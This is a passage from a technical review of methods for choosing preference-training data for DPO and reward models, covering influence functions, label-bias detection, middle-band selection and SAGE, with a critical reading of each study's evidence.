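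If the gradients have equal lengths, some correlation between them does little harm. It shrinks the expected gain without changing its sign, although it can change which pair ranks first. Unequal lengths are more serious. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4, with orthogonal gradients whose squared lengths are 1 and 2. The bracket is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the step should make the model worse. Subtracting 0.4 from every evaluation score can't affect which model is best, but it changes the bracket to 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, so the same step should make the model better. Without equal lengths, then, the sign of the estimate can depend on where the evaluation scale has its zero. Responses of different lengths will often have gradients of different sizes, so the assumption is a strong one. The two works that Jin and colleagues cite for it are, by their titles, about gradient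 imbalance and gradient entanglement in preference training, which are the conditions under which the assumptions fail.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is modest. If the objective is smooth and the DPO direction has a positive dot product with the objective's true gradient, a small enough step along that direction will not lower the average score. The true gradient is unavailable, so the method estimates it from two responses. That estimate would be unbiased if both responses were independent random samples, but the method picks them out of ten based on their scores. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the method as climbing a "selection-tilted objective" rather than the objective they set out to improve. The guarantee also covers only a single small step, while their training runs last five epochs.

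The experiments used Llama-2-7B, trained on four writing tasks with data from the 50 users selected for evaluation. ROUGE scores measured the word overlap between each response and the user's real text. The results below are for ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words.

| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.227 | 0.341 |
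| Largest score gap only | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| Score gap and margin | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Both versions of the rule beat every earlier method on this measure. Adding the margin hardly improves the result except on headlines, so nearly all of the gain comes from picking the responses with the largest gap in ROUGE.

One would also expect the gain without any theory about gradients, because Jin and colleagues selected pairs by ROUGE and then tested the models by ROUGE. Their other measure, METEOR, also compares the wording with that of the user's text, and on book reviews ordinary DPO scored higher on METEOR than either version of the rule. The two competing methods that also pick pairs from the model's own samples use likelihood and not the user's text, so the new rule has better information. The comparison also lacks a size-matched random baseline, which would take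 two of the ten responses at random and mark the one with the higher ROUGE score as chosen. The results support using the evaluation score to build pairs, if one is available, but they are weak evidence that gradient alignment is why this works.

### Preference gradients as a guide to other data

*ProDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses preference pairs only as the target, to choose instruction-tuning data. Two models answer each target prompt, GPT-4 judges which answer is better, and the method computes DPO gradients from the resulting pairs. An instruction example scores high if its gradient has high cosine similarity to these preference gradients, that is, if imitating its response would also make the better answers more probable relative to the worse ones.

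They also build a set of pairs in which the worse answer is marked as chosen, and they penalize examples whose gradients align with it. On a small Llama model, using both sets worked considerably better than merging all the pairs into one correctly labelled set. Simulated annealing sets the balance between reward and penalty separately for each example. This step is hard to justify because its objective is linear in those balances. If each balance must stay between 0 and 1, the best choice for each example is to use only the reward or only the penalty.

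With 5 percent of the data and Llama-2-7B, Guo and colleagues report 50.8 on MMLU, 56.6 on TyDiQA and 43.1 on BBH, compared with 50.2, 56.2 and 41.5 for LESS. The differences on MMLU and TyDiQA are no larger than the variation between seeds that LESS showed on those tasks. The improvement on BBH is larger, and Guo and colleagues attribute it to the written-out reasoning in BBH answers. MMLU answers are single letters, so two responses offer little to compare.

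## The case for using influence functions to find and remove bad pairs

Ranking pairs by gradient similarity is mainly a way to find the best ones, but other researchers care more about finding the worst. If most of a dataset is sound, the developer will train on nearly all of it, so the order of the good pairs makes little difference, while a minority of wrong labels can teach the model unwanted behavior. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) worry in particular about biases that many labelers share, which don't average out as the dataset grows. Examples include preferring the longer response whatever its quality, or the one that flatters the user.

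Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that finding harmful pairs requires curvature information. The general argument is reasonable. A wrong label can change the model a lot if it is on an unusual prompt, where few other pairs counteract it, but hardly at all if thousands of correct pairs do. The inverse Hessian in the general influence formula is supposed to account for this difference.

### Applying the inverse Hessian without forming it

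The influence score doesn't need the inverse Hessian itself, only its product with the target gradient. With damping λ, this product is the vector x that solves

(H + λI) x = ∇target loss

A pair's score is then the dot product of x and the pair's gradient, so once x is available, scoring a pair takes no more computation than gradient similarity does.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias solve for x with the conjugate gradient method, which finds the solution as the minimum of a bowl-shaped function. It starts at x = 0 and moves along the target gradient to the function's lowest point on that line. It then picks a new direction that won't undo the progress so far, and repeats. Each step needs the product of H and some vector p. Taking the dot product of the training loss gradient with p and differentiating the result gives Hp without computing H itself. *ZOIF* (2026), a paper on estimating influence with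 fewer computing resources, lists LiSSA as another classical method that relies on such products.

After one step, x is still a multiple of the target gradient, so the ranking is the same as with gradient similarity. The number of steps, like the damping, therefore affects how much curvature enters the score.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias estimate H from a new batch of 20 training pairs at every conjugate gradient step. This saves memory, but the method requires a fixed matrix, and if the matrix changes, a new direction can undo earlier progress. They also solve a separate system for each of their 100 target pairs and average the scores. With an exact solver, solving once for the mean target gradient would give the same result with about a hundredth of the computation.

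DataInf, which Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, designed with LoRA in mind, needs no iteration. It replaces the Hessian with an average of outer products, one for each training example's gradient with itself, and handles each layer separately. Then, instead of inverting the average of these matrices, it inverts each example's damped matrix and averages the inverses. A single example's matrix has a simple inverse, so the score for one layer is

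score(pair) ≈ (1/λ) × [v · g − average over training pairs i of (v · gᵢ)(gᵢ · g) / (λ + |gᵢ|²)]

where v is the target gradient, g is the gradient of the pair, and gᵢ is the gradient of training pair i. The full score is the sum over layers.

The first term in the brackets is gradient similarity. The second reduces the score for whatever the pair and the target both share with the rest of the training data. This correction is limited because the fractions it removes along any set of perpendicular directions add up to less than one. If all training gradients lie along one line, DataInf removes nearly all of that component. If they spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, it reduces each component by at most 1 percent. In a layer of 10,000 parameters, the exact inverse with the damping that Kwon and colleagues use would reduce each by 99.9 percent. DataInf is therefore close to gradient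 similarity with the most common direction removed. That can still be a big improvement, since a component common to all gradients made the dot product misleading in Koh and Liang's experiment with handwritten digits.

Kwon and colleagues tested DataInf on RoBERTa, a language model small enough for them to invert the damped matrices exactly. On a paraphrase-detection dataset, DataInf scores had a correlation of 0.64 with scores computed from the exact inverse, compared with 0.50 for gradient similarity and 0.45 for LiSSA, which often failed to converge. After they flipped 20 percent of the labels at random, DataInf found the flipped examples about as well as the exact scores did and better than gradient similarity on all four datasets. These results favour some correction for curvature, although even the exact scores were not computed by retraining the model.

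DataInf uses outer products of gradients in place of the Hessian, which can misweight preference pairs. For a pair with margin m, the outer product has weight (1 − σ(m))², while the Hessian term has weight σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). The two agree on average if labels follow the model's own probabilities, but wrong labels don't. A mislabelled pair at margin −3 gets about twenty times its Hessian weight, and a well-learned pair at margin 3 gets about a twentieth. If many mislabelled pairs share a gradient direction, DataInf will overestimate the curvature in that direction and shrink their scores toward zero, so a common error may be harder to find than an isolated one.

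### Removing the worst pairs from a set of summaries

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested the conjugate-gradient version on the TL;DR dataset, in which crowd workers chose the better of two summaries of the same text. To save compute, they discarded pairs in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens, which left about 8,500 pairs. They also left out the original text, so the reward model saw only the summaries.

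Researchers trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, scored every training pair against 100 held-out pairs, removed some of the training pairs, and retrained from the original checkpoint. They tested the models on 1,000 other pairs. The largest improvement over training on all the pairs was 1.5 percent, which came from removing the worst 10 percent by influence score.

With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy between 50 and 70 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points (at 60 percent, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000) = 0.0155). The improvement is therefore about one standard error of a single measurement. Comparing two models would raise the standard error to about 2.2 points if their errors were independent. They are probably not independent, because both models answered the same test pairs, but retraining adds variation of its own, and 10 percent was the best of several pruning levels. Fein and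 Aranguiz-Dias say the gain over training on everything is not statistically significant. Confirming a gain of 1.5 points with independent errors would take around 8,000 test pairs.

Pruning by gradient similarity instead gave about the same accuracy as random removal, so it seemed useless for finding harmful pairs. It did much better at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30 percent of pairs ranked highest by gradient similarity lowered accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30 percent by influence score lowered it only to about 56 percent. The 6-point gap is nearly three standard errors, which makes it the experiment's most solid result, and it favours gradient similarity, which does not use curvature.

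A model trained on the other 70 percent, or almost 6,000 pairs, learned nothing useful for the test. This may be because, without the original text, a reward model can only learn a few general preferences about summaries. The pairs with the highest gradient similarity would then push hardest toward those preferences, and the remaining pairs may roughly cancel out. The result shows that the top pairs matter to the full dataset, but not that training on them alone would work well.

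### The proposed role of curvature

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that helpful pairs lie in flat regions of parameter space, where the model has not learned much. The inverse Hessian would be close to the identity there, so both scores should work. Harmful pairs would lie on steep slopes because they contradict the rest of the data, and only the influence function would account for the steepness.

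If so, the two rankings should agree about the best pairs and differ about the worst. Their comparison shows the opposite, since the rankings agree strongly on the worst pairs and only at about chance level on the best. The agreement on the worst pairs also makes the pruning result hard to interpret. If both methods remove largely the same harmful pairs, the resulting models should perform about equally well, and the small advantage of influence functions is more likely to be noise.

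There are also problems with the theory. In a flat direction, the Hessian is close to zero, not the identity, so with damping of 0.01 the inverse multiplies a component in that direction by about 100. The Hessian is also the same for every pair being scored, so harmful pairs have no separate curvature around them. Nor does a steep slope imply strong curvature. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives each pair's contribution to the DPO Hessian in a log-linear model, where a response's log-probability is linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. That contribution is an outer product scaled by β²σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is largest when the margin m is zero and approaches zero when the model is confidently wrong, where the slope is steepest.

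A simpler explanation is that the model still gets the harmful pairs wrong, so they have large gradients and stand out in both rankings. The helpful pairs, which the model has partly learned, may have similar scores, and a little noise from the solver's changing batches could then reorder them in the influence ranking. Gradient similarity doesn't use a solver, so it wouldn't have this noise. Running the influence calculation twice with different batches would show how much of the disagreement comes from the solver.

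Kwon and colleagues also provide evidence that correcting for curvature can improve the search for helpful examples as well as harmful ones. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on ten types of math problem and used each score to find helpful training examples, meaning those of the same type as a test problem. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the right type ranks above one of another type. Gradient similarity reached 0.77, while DataInf, which corrects for curvature, was almost perfect at 1.00.

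### Detecting biased labels

Min and colleagues provide stronger evidence for using influence scores to find bad labels. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful response. To create a length bias, they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels so that the longer response became the chosen one. In a second dataset, they flipped 4.17 percent of the labels in favour of the response that GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro had rated more sycophantic.

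Each bias had its own target set. For length, they used 2,629 held-out pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, called the Concise set. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the chosen response was less sycophantic. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B with LoRA and scored the training pairs with DataInf, after compressing each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Compression hardly affected detection. The AUC for length bias was 0.800 with compression and 0.794 without it.

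The table compares influence scores with the reward model's confidence in the label, the entropy of its prediction, and two measures of how far a pair's activations are from those of the target set. AUC now measures how often a flipped pair ranks as more suspicious than an unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision summarizes the share of flagged pairs that are flipped, and guessing gives about 0.066 for length and 0.042 for sycophancy.

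| Score | Length: AUC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |

Influence scores also caught more flipped pairs than GPT-4o or Gemini-1.5-Pro did at the same rate of false alarms. The advantage over GPT-4o was 5.3 percent for length and 14.8 percent for sycophancy.

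For length bias, an even simpler baseline would flag every pair whose chosen response is the longer one, and by construction it would catch every flipped pair. Judging by the share of labels that Min and colleagues had to flip, about 67 percent of the original pairs already favoured the longer response, which would give this rule an AUC of about 0.64. That is better than the four other scores in the table but well below the 0.80 for influence scores, so influence scores pick up more than length. However, the baselines don't include gradient similarity, so the comparison doesn't show whether correcting for curvature helped.

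The scores are less suited to automatic removal than the AUC suggests. To catch 80 percent of the flipped labels in the length experiment (about 790 pairs), a developer would also have to flag about 4,700 unflipped pairs. Some of those may already have been mislabelled in the original dataset. When Min and colleagues applied the method to that dataset, human annotators judged 47 of the 100 most harmful pairs to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, only 13 were mislabelled. This test used no artificial errors, and I would not expect such a large difference by chance.

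At this hit rate, removing pairs is safer than swapping their labels, because swapping all 100 would fix 47 and break 38. Xiao and Aranguri found swaps more effective than removal on OLMo 2, but they were targeting one narrow behaviour.

Min and colleagues relabeled pairs and retrained their reward models. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting models on the Concise set and on the Verbose set, which contains the other 3,492 held-out pairs. The last column is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by set size.

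| Training labels | Concise | Verbose | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| With added length bias | 49.9 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Worst 3.28% relabelled | 54.5 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Worst 6.56% relabelled | 59.4 | 40.8 | 48.8 |
| Worst 9.84% relabelled | 64.1 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| Original labels | 58.5 | 41.8 | 49.0 |

Relabelling raised accuracy on the Concise set by 14 points, to a higher level than with the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that it also corrected biases already in the data. But the Concise set was the target set used to compute the scores, so some of the gain is by design, and accuracy on the Verbose set fell by 7 points. None of these models, including the one trained on the original labels, does better than chance on the combined set. Relabelling mostly made the model favour shorter responses, and there is little sign that it improved the model's accuracy in judging helpfulness.

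The sycophancy results look better. Relabelling 6.26 percent of the pairs raised combined accuracy from 64 to 70 percent, compared with 68 percent for the original labels. The model gained 28 correct answers on the 171 target pairs but lost 9 on the 150 pairs outside the target set.

Detection depends heavily on the target set. A target set of about 50 pairs was enough for accurate detection, but one drawn from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, lowered the AUC for detecting bias to 0.620. An influence score measures whether a pair conflicts with the target set, and a correctly labeled pair can conflict with it too.

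### Guiding a non-expert labeler

Min and colleagues also used influence scores to correct the labeler instead of the labels. In their simulation, an expert, Alice, labels 432 pairs from HelpSteer2 and a non-expert, Bob, labels 8,218. Both see the same ratings of each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and prefer the response with the higher weighted sum. They differ only in their weights. Alice gives verbosity a negative weight, for instance, while Bob's weights are all positive. Bob initially agrees with Alice on about 73 percent of his pairs.

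The procedure trains a reward model on Bob's labels and computes each pair's influence on the loss over Alice's labels. It treats the more harmful half of Bob's pairs as mistakes and the other half as correct, then fits a linear classifier to separate the halves using the differences in ratings. The classifier's weights become Bob's new weights. Averaged over five versions of Bob, agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, while reward model accuracy rose by only 2.2. Replacing influence with either activation distance made Bob's weights worse.

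Splitting the pairs in half overestimates Bob's errors, since only about 27 percent of his labels differ from Alice's, but the classifier apparently works despite this. The simulation also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, because real experts and non-experts would often disagree about the ratings themselves, and a person can't adopt new weights exactly. Min and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

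### From reward models to DPO

Both studies train reward models with the same pairwise logistic loss as DPO, except that a difference in rewards replaces DPO's margin. The solvers, the DataInf formula and the effect of swapping a label therefore hold for both reward models and DPO.

A reward model's margin shows which response the model currently scores higher, whereas a DPO margin shows how far training has moved the model from the reference. A pair can therefore have a positive DPO margin even though the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. For a log-linear model, Yang and colleagues write the reference model's contribution as a fixed offset for each pair, which leaves the difference vector unchanged but affects the pair's weight and its contribution to the Hessian.

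DPO also adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, while a reward model produces a single number at the last token. The resulting length bias in DPO gradients could put long responses at both ends of the ranking, making it harder to find labels biased toward length.

Curvature is also harder to handle. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, gives negative curvature as one reason they may not work well for language models. For a neural network, the Hessian of the DPO loss has an outer-product term and a second term that comes from the curvature of the log-probabilities and can be negative. At zero margin with β = 0.1, the outer-product term has a coefficient of 0.0025 and the second term has a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.25 and 0.5 in a reward model. The actual sizes of the terms also depend on the matrices these coefficients multiply, but the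 damping and approximations used for reward models can't simply be reused.

Some methods deal with bad labels in DPO without influence scores. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several, including cDPO, which softens every label according to an estimated noise rate, and ROPO, which alternates between noise-tolerant training and filtering. Yang and colleagues remove the pairs that would do the most damage if their labels were wrong, without trying to identify which labels are wrong. None of these methods requires a target set, but softening all labels equally does not single out a bias that labelers share, and removing pairs by potential damage also discards correct labels.

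*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of influence functions with DPO, and it uses them to choose pairs to add. Each added pair is a tie, meaning two equally good responses that differ in some irrelevant feature. Training on ties with randomly assigned labels discourages the model from relying on that feature. Each tie's score estimates how much training on it would reduce the margins on a separate set of ties.

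Moya and colleagues added one tie at a time to a log-linear model's data and trained the model to the new optimum. The influence formula predicted the direction of the change for 99.8 percent of ties, with an overall relative error of 4.2 percent. This is good evidence that the formula works for the DPO loss when its assumptions hold.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using DPO with LoRA, and approximated the Hessian by its outer-product part, which can't be negative. In one task the model recommended hotels, and in the other it chose between responses with different numbers of emojis. In both tasks, ties chosen by influence gave higher average accuracy than the same number of random ties on test data where the irrelevant feature pointed to the wrong answer. But choosing the ties with the largest absolute margins, which requires no gradients or Hessian, worked about as well on hotels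 and better on emojis.

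## The case against taking the highest-scoring pairs

Developers who keep the highest-scoring pairs or delete the lowest-scoring ones assume that a higher score always means a better pair. Some researchers think this assumption is wrong for the highest scores. A pair may score very high because it fits the particular examples in the target set, which are only a sample of the preferences the developer cares about. It may also have such a large gradient that a training step on it is unstable. If either problem is common among the highest-scoring pairs, they are not the best training data.

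### Training on the low, middle and high thirds

Zhang and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. The highest-rated response became the chosen one, and a random one of the other three became the rejected one. They drew 5,000 pairs for training, 3,000 for the target set and 300 for testing. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, on the 5,000 pairs with DPO for five epochs.

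After each epoch, they scored every training pair by gradient similarity and sorted the pairs into three equal groups. They continued DPO from that checkpoint on one group at a time and tracked the loss and the mean margin on the test pairs. Both models showed the same pattern.

| Training group | Test loss | Mean test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Low third | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Middle third | Falls steadily | Rises |
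| High third | Falls, then rises | Keeps rising |

The result for the low third is expected, since those pairs point away from the target. The result for the high third is more surprising because the average loss and the average margin rose together, even though the DPO loss of a single pair always falls when its margin rises. Both averages can only rise if the margins spread out.

Suppose ten test pairs each have a margin of 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.47. Further training raises three of the margins to 6 and lowers the other seven to −1. The mean margin more than doubles, to 1.1, but the average loss also nearly doubles, to 0.92. Loss can't go below zero, so it falls by only about 0.47 on each of the three improved pairs, while it rises by about 0.84 on each of the other seven.

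Zhang and colleagues explain the high third this way, writing in their conference slides that such data "amplifies a few pairs but harms many others", which they call overfitting. But the loss and the mean margin would look the same if training helped many pairs and harmed a few. If eight margins rise to 3 and two fall to −6, the mean margin is 1.2 and the loss is 1.24, yet the model now ranks eight of the ten pairs correctly instead of three. The share of test pairs with a positive margin would distinguish these cases.

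From these results Zhang and colleagues derive the truncated influence function, which is a rule for keeping pairs and not a new score:

keep the pair if lower limit < score(pair) < upper limit

The limits are percentiles of the scores, so the rule keeps a middle band and discards both ends. The band depends on the model because the scores do.

They also repeated the experiment with larger, overlapping groups, each containing 60 percent of the pairs, and got similar curves. This is a demanding test because the middle group (20th to 80th percentile) and the high group (40th to 100th) share two thirds of their pairs. The high group only replaces the pairs between the 20th and 40th percentiles with the top fifth of the ranking. If the difference in the curves is real, the top fifth is worse to train on than pairs that score well below the median.

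The rule also improved a model's responses. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of Pythia-410M, a model small enough to compute all the gradients, on the middle band and another on all the pairs. As judged by a language model, the middle-band copy's responses beat the starting model's 85.4 percent of the time on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 75.3 percent for the copy trained on all the pairs. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions, the figures were 86.2 and 73.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these with a model trained on the same number of top-scoring pairs, so the result supports discarding the two ends together but doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the top.

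### Does an imperfect target set explain it?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem with the highest-scoring pairs to the target set. Annotators disagree about what makes a response good, so the mean target gradient is an imperfect guide to what people want, and pairs that match it extremely closely may also match its errors.

They support this with a short calculation. If a fraction of the target set is corrupted, each pair's observed score is its true score plus an error. The correlation between the two is

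ρ = √(variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors))

More corruption lowers ρ, so fewer of the pairs with the highest observed scores also have the highest true scores. The same is true at the bottom of the ranking, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle tends to be more reliable.

The correlation does fall, but that doesn't make the top pairs a worse choice than the middle ones. If the errors are independent of the true scores, the best linear estimate of a pair's true score is ρ² times as far from the average as its observed score. With ρ = 0.7, a pair that scores 4 units above average is probably worth about 2, and one that scores 1 unit above is worth about 0.5. The top pairs are still worth more than the middle ones, so noise of this kind can shrink the benefit of choosing them but can't make the choice harmful.

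A poor target set does not explain a rising test loss well either. The test pairs come from the same dataset as the target pairs, with the same annotator and the same biases, so matching the target set's biases should lower the test loss too. A poor target set could, however, explain why a model with a low test loss writes bad responses.

A more likely cause is that the score estimates the effect of one small step, while Zhang and colleagues took many steps. By construction, the gradients in the high third all have a large component in the target's direction, so their steps add up and the model moves quickly in that direction. Gradients in the middle third agree less with each other and partly cancel. Training on the high third may therefore overfit sooner, and further training then makes the margins more extreme. The high third's test loss does fall at first. The fairest comparison would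 use the lowest test loss each group reaches, since a developer can stop training there.

Training on the middle third also changes the model less because that third contains the pairs the model has already learned. Zhang and colleagues count these pairs as high-quality data, but being harmless is a weaker reason to select them than being high-quality.

### How far the result extends

Zhang and colleagues scored the pairs after the model had already trained on all of them, up to five times. Their experiment therefore shows which pairs are worth repeating, and these may not be the pairs a new model should see. A pair that still scores high after several epochs either has a very large gradient or is one the model has failed to learn.

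Experiments that trained models without this history support taking the highest-scoring pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's reward model learned nothing useful without the pairs that scored highest on gradient similarity, and Nayak and colleagues got the lowest target loss from the examples closest to the target. Neither experiment used DPO, but both suggest that the top pairs contain a lot of what a model needs to learn the first time.

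The experiments are also small. With 300 test pairs, an accuracy of 65 percent would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, and a few pairs with very negative margins can move the average loss. The results agree across two models and several checkpoints, which makes a fluke less likely, but all the runs share the same training and test pairs. Both models have about a billion parameters or fewer, and larger models might overfit faster or more slowly.

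Finally, the three-way split makes the rule look more drastic than it is in practice. For larger models, Zhang and colleagues applied the band to substitutes for the influence score that take less compute (the LossDiff-IRM method). They tried cutting 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent from each end and settled on about 10 percent. A band from the 10th to the 90th percentile still includes 70 percent of the top third. They also chose the cut using the same benchmarks on which they report results, so the reported gains are somewhat optimistic. And because they always moved the two limits together, the gain might come mostly from cutting the bottom tenth, which few people would oppose.

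### SAGE and the pairs a model gets confidently wrong

High-scoring pairs can also make training unstable. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* that the pairs with the largest gradients often produce noisy updates, and that a good pair combines a strong error signal with low curvature. Their method, SAGE (stability-aware gradient efficiency), selects pairs by the ratio of error signal to curvature.

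Their dataset has 4,134 pairs of long written solutions to mathematics problems, with a correct solution chosen and an incorrect one rejected in each pair. They took 1,659 pairs from an existing dataset, after discarding duplicates and pairs in which both solutions reached the same final answer. For the other 2,475, they used a small reasoning model to write the rejected solutions and kept only those whose final answer differed from the known answer.

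The ratio comes from a standard result in optimization. Near the current point, moving the margin up by a small amount δ changes the loss by about −gδ + ½cδ², where g is the size of the slope and c is the curvature. This is lowest at δ = g/c, where the loss has fallen by g²/(2c). Let p = σ(m) be the model's confidence that the chosen response is better. For the loss −log p, the slope has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p). Leaving out the factor of ½, which is the same for every pair, gives

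score(pair) = (1 − p)² / (p(1 − p))

Wu and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The score is 1 at p = 0.5 and highest when the model is confidently wrong (p near 0), where the slope is steep and the curvature is small. They call these pairs "stable confident errors".

Cancelling 1 − p simplifies the score to (1 − p)/p, which equals e^(−m). A margin of −3 gives a score of about 20, and a margin of 3 gives about 0.05. The score therefore ranks pairs by margin, lowest first. The slope alone gives the same order, so dividing by curvature changes only the sizes of the scores, even with the small constant included. Wu and colleagues describe signal and stability as two separate dimensions, but here both are functions of the same margin, so a pair's signal and curvature can't vary independently.

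This score also has no separate target set. It applies the general influence formula with the pair itself as the target, so it estimates how much training on a pair could reduce the loss on that pair. This measures how much the model has left to learn from the pair, but whether that is worth learning depends entirely on the label.

### From the margin to the SAGE score

SAGE differs from this simple ranking because Wu and colleagues train with noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) instead of DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two responses, whereas NCA has separate logistic terms for each response. Its terms use the response's implicit reward r, which is β times its log-probability gain over the reference model. SAGE computes the ratio for each response separately, adds the two and divides by the total number of tokens in the pair. Without the small constant, this comes to

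SAGE score = (e^(−r of chosen) + e^(r of rejected)) / number of tokens

Wu and colleagues divide by length so that long solutions don't dominate, but this may overcorrect. Before training, both rewards are zero and every pair scores 2 divided by its length, so the shortest pairs rank first. Later, a pair with half as many tokens as another gets the same score if both of its rewards are better by about 0.7. Solutions to math problems vary widely in length, so SAGE may partly be selecting for short pairs. None of the baselines ranks by length alone.

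The curvature term does affect the ranking here. Without it, each response adds at most 1 to the numerator, however wrong the model is, so length can easily decide the ranking. The term lets a confident error outweigh a large difference in length. Wu and colleagues found that removing it from SAGE lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on each of two harder benchmarks, Minerva and Gaokao, roughly as much as dropping score-based selection. They take this to confirm that high-curvature pairs destabilize training. But when they picked the pairs with the highest current loss, accuracy was only 0.4 points below SAGE on Minerva and 1.6 points below on Gaokao. The curvature term may help mainly by limiting the influence of length.

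### Scores that change during training

Selecting pairs by a score computed once, before the main training run, relies on the ranking staying roughly the same during training. Wu and colleagues tested this by computing the simple score for all 4,134 pairs after 50, 150 and 250 training steps on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The rank correlation between early and late checkpoints was below 0.5, so a selection made at step 50 would be quite different from one made at step 250.

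Some of this drift comes from the order in which the model trains on the pairs. With 16 pairs per step, the model had trained on about 800 pairs by step 50 and about 4,000 by step 250. At step 50, a pair could have a low margin because the model hadn't trained on it yet. Margins are also small that early, so minor fluctuations can change the ranking. Comparing checkpoints at the end of each full pass through the data would show how much the ranking changes for other reasons.

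Any score that depends on the margin, including gradient similarity, will still drift somewhat, because learning a pair reduces its weight. A developer who trains for a long time on a fixed selection of top pairs eventually trains on pairs that no longer score highest. This fits what happened to the high third in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

SAGE deals with drift by scoring pairs during training. It splits the dataset into pools and, every 25 steps, scores the next pool with the current model. At first it keeps every pair in a pool, and by the end it keeps 40 percent. The early pools contain mostly easy pairs, in which another language model judged the rejected solution obviously flawed. Later pools contain more of the difficult ones. Scoring a pool requires only a forward pass.

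### Are high-curvature pairs unstable?

When Wu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the length of the gradient often jumped. It jumped less when they trained on selected pairs. They acknowledge that these spikes don't prove that curvature is the cause, so they also used Hessian-vector products to measure the curvature of the training loss along each pair's own gradient. They counted a step as a spike if its gradient was more than twice as long as the running median over 20 steps. For the quarter of pairs with the highest curvature, 21 percent of the steps that included them were spikes, compared with 5 percent for the low-curvature pairs that SAGE kept.

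This is a large difference, but both measurements depend on how far a training step on the pair can move its margin. For a logistic loss, the gradient's length is 1 − p times the length of the margin's gradient, and the measured curvature includes p(1 − p) times the square of the margin gradient's length. A pair with a long margin gradient will therefore tend to have high curvature and cause spikes at any value of p. The experiment gives good reason to be cautious about pairs with long gradients, but it is weaker evidence for the SAGE score, which uses p(1 − p) and leaves out the margin gradient's length.

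### Results on mathematics problems

Wu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight mathematics benchmarks, and the table shows average accuracy in percent. They tried both ranking by gradient length and a version of LESS adapted to preference pairs on the smallest model only.

| Training pairs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.53 | 45.08 | 55.08 | 69.82 |
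| All pairs | 36.03 | 46.00 | 56.64 | 70.83 |
| Random, same number as SAGE | 35.43 | 43.90 | 54.01 | 69.99 |
| Longest gradients | 35.69 | – | – | – |
| Adapted LESS | 36.58 | – | – | – |
| SAGE | 37.46 | 47.65 | 59.04 | 71.80 |

SAGE has the highest average for every model. Choosing the pairs with the largest gradients was hardly better than choosing at random, which suggests that a large gradient does not by itself indicate a useful pair.

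The averages overstate SAGE's advantage because two of the eight benchmarks are very small. AIME24 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, yet each counts as much as CollegeMath, which has 2,818. Without those two, SAGE's lead over training on all pairs falls from 1.0–2.4 points to 0.3–1.1 points, and its lead over LESS falls from 0.9 points to 0.2.

On the smallest model, Wu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with five random seeds. SAGE averaged 37.3 percent, compared with 36.1 for all pairs and 35.3 for random pairs, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 0.8. They report a p-value of about 0.008 for the difference between SAGE and all pairs, so SAGE does seem to help, at least for this model. They did not repeat the LESS run, and the 0.9-point gap between single runs of SAGE and LESS is about what these standard deviations would produce by chance, so the results don't show that SAGE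 is better than choosing the pairs closest to a target.

### Keeping or dropping confident errors

SAGE and middle-band selection can disagree about the same pair. A pair that the model gets confidently wrong has nearly the maximum weight in the DPO gradient, so its influence score will usually be far from zero. That puts it near the top or bottom of the influence ranking, depending on whether its gradient points toward or away from the target. Selecting the middle band may drop the pair in either case, while SAGE would rank it first.

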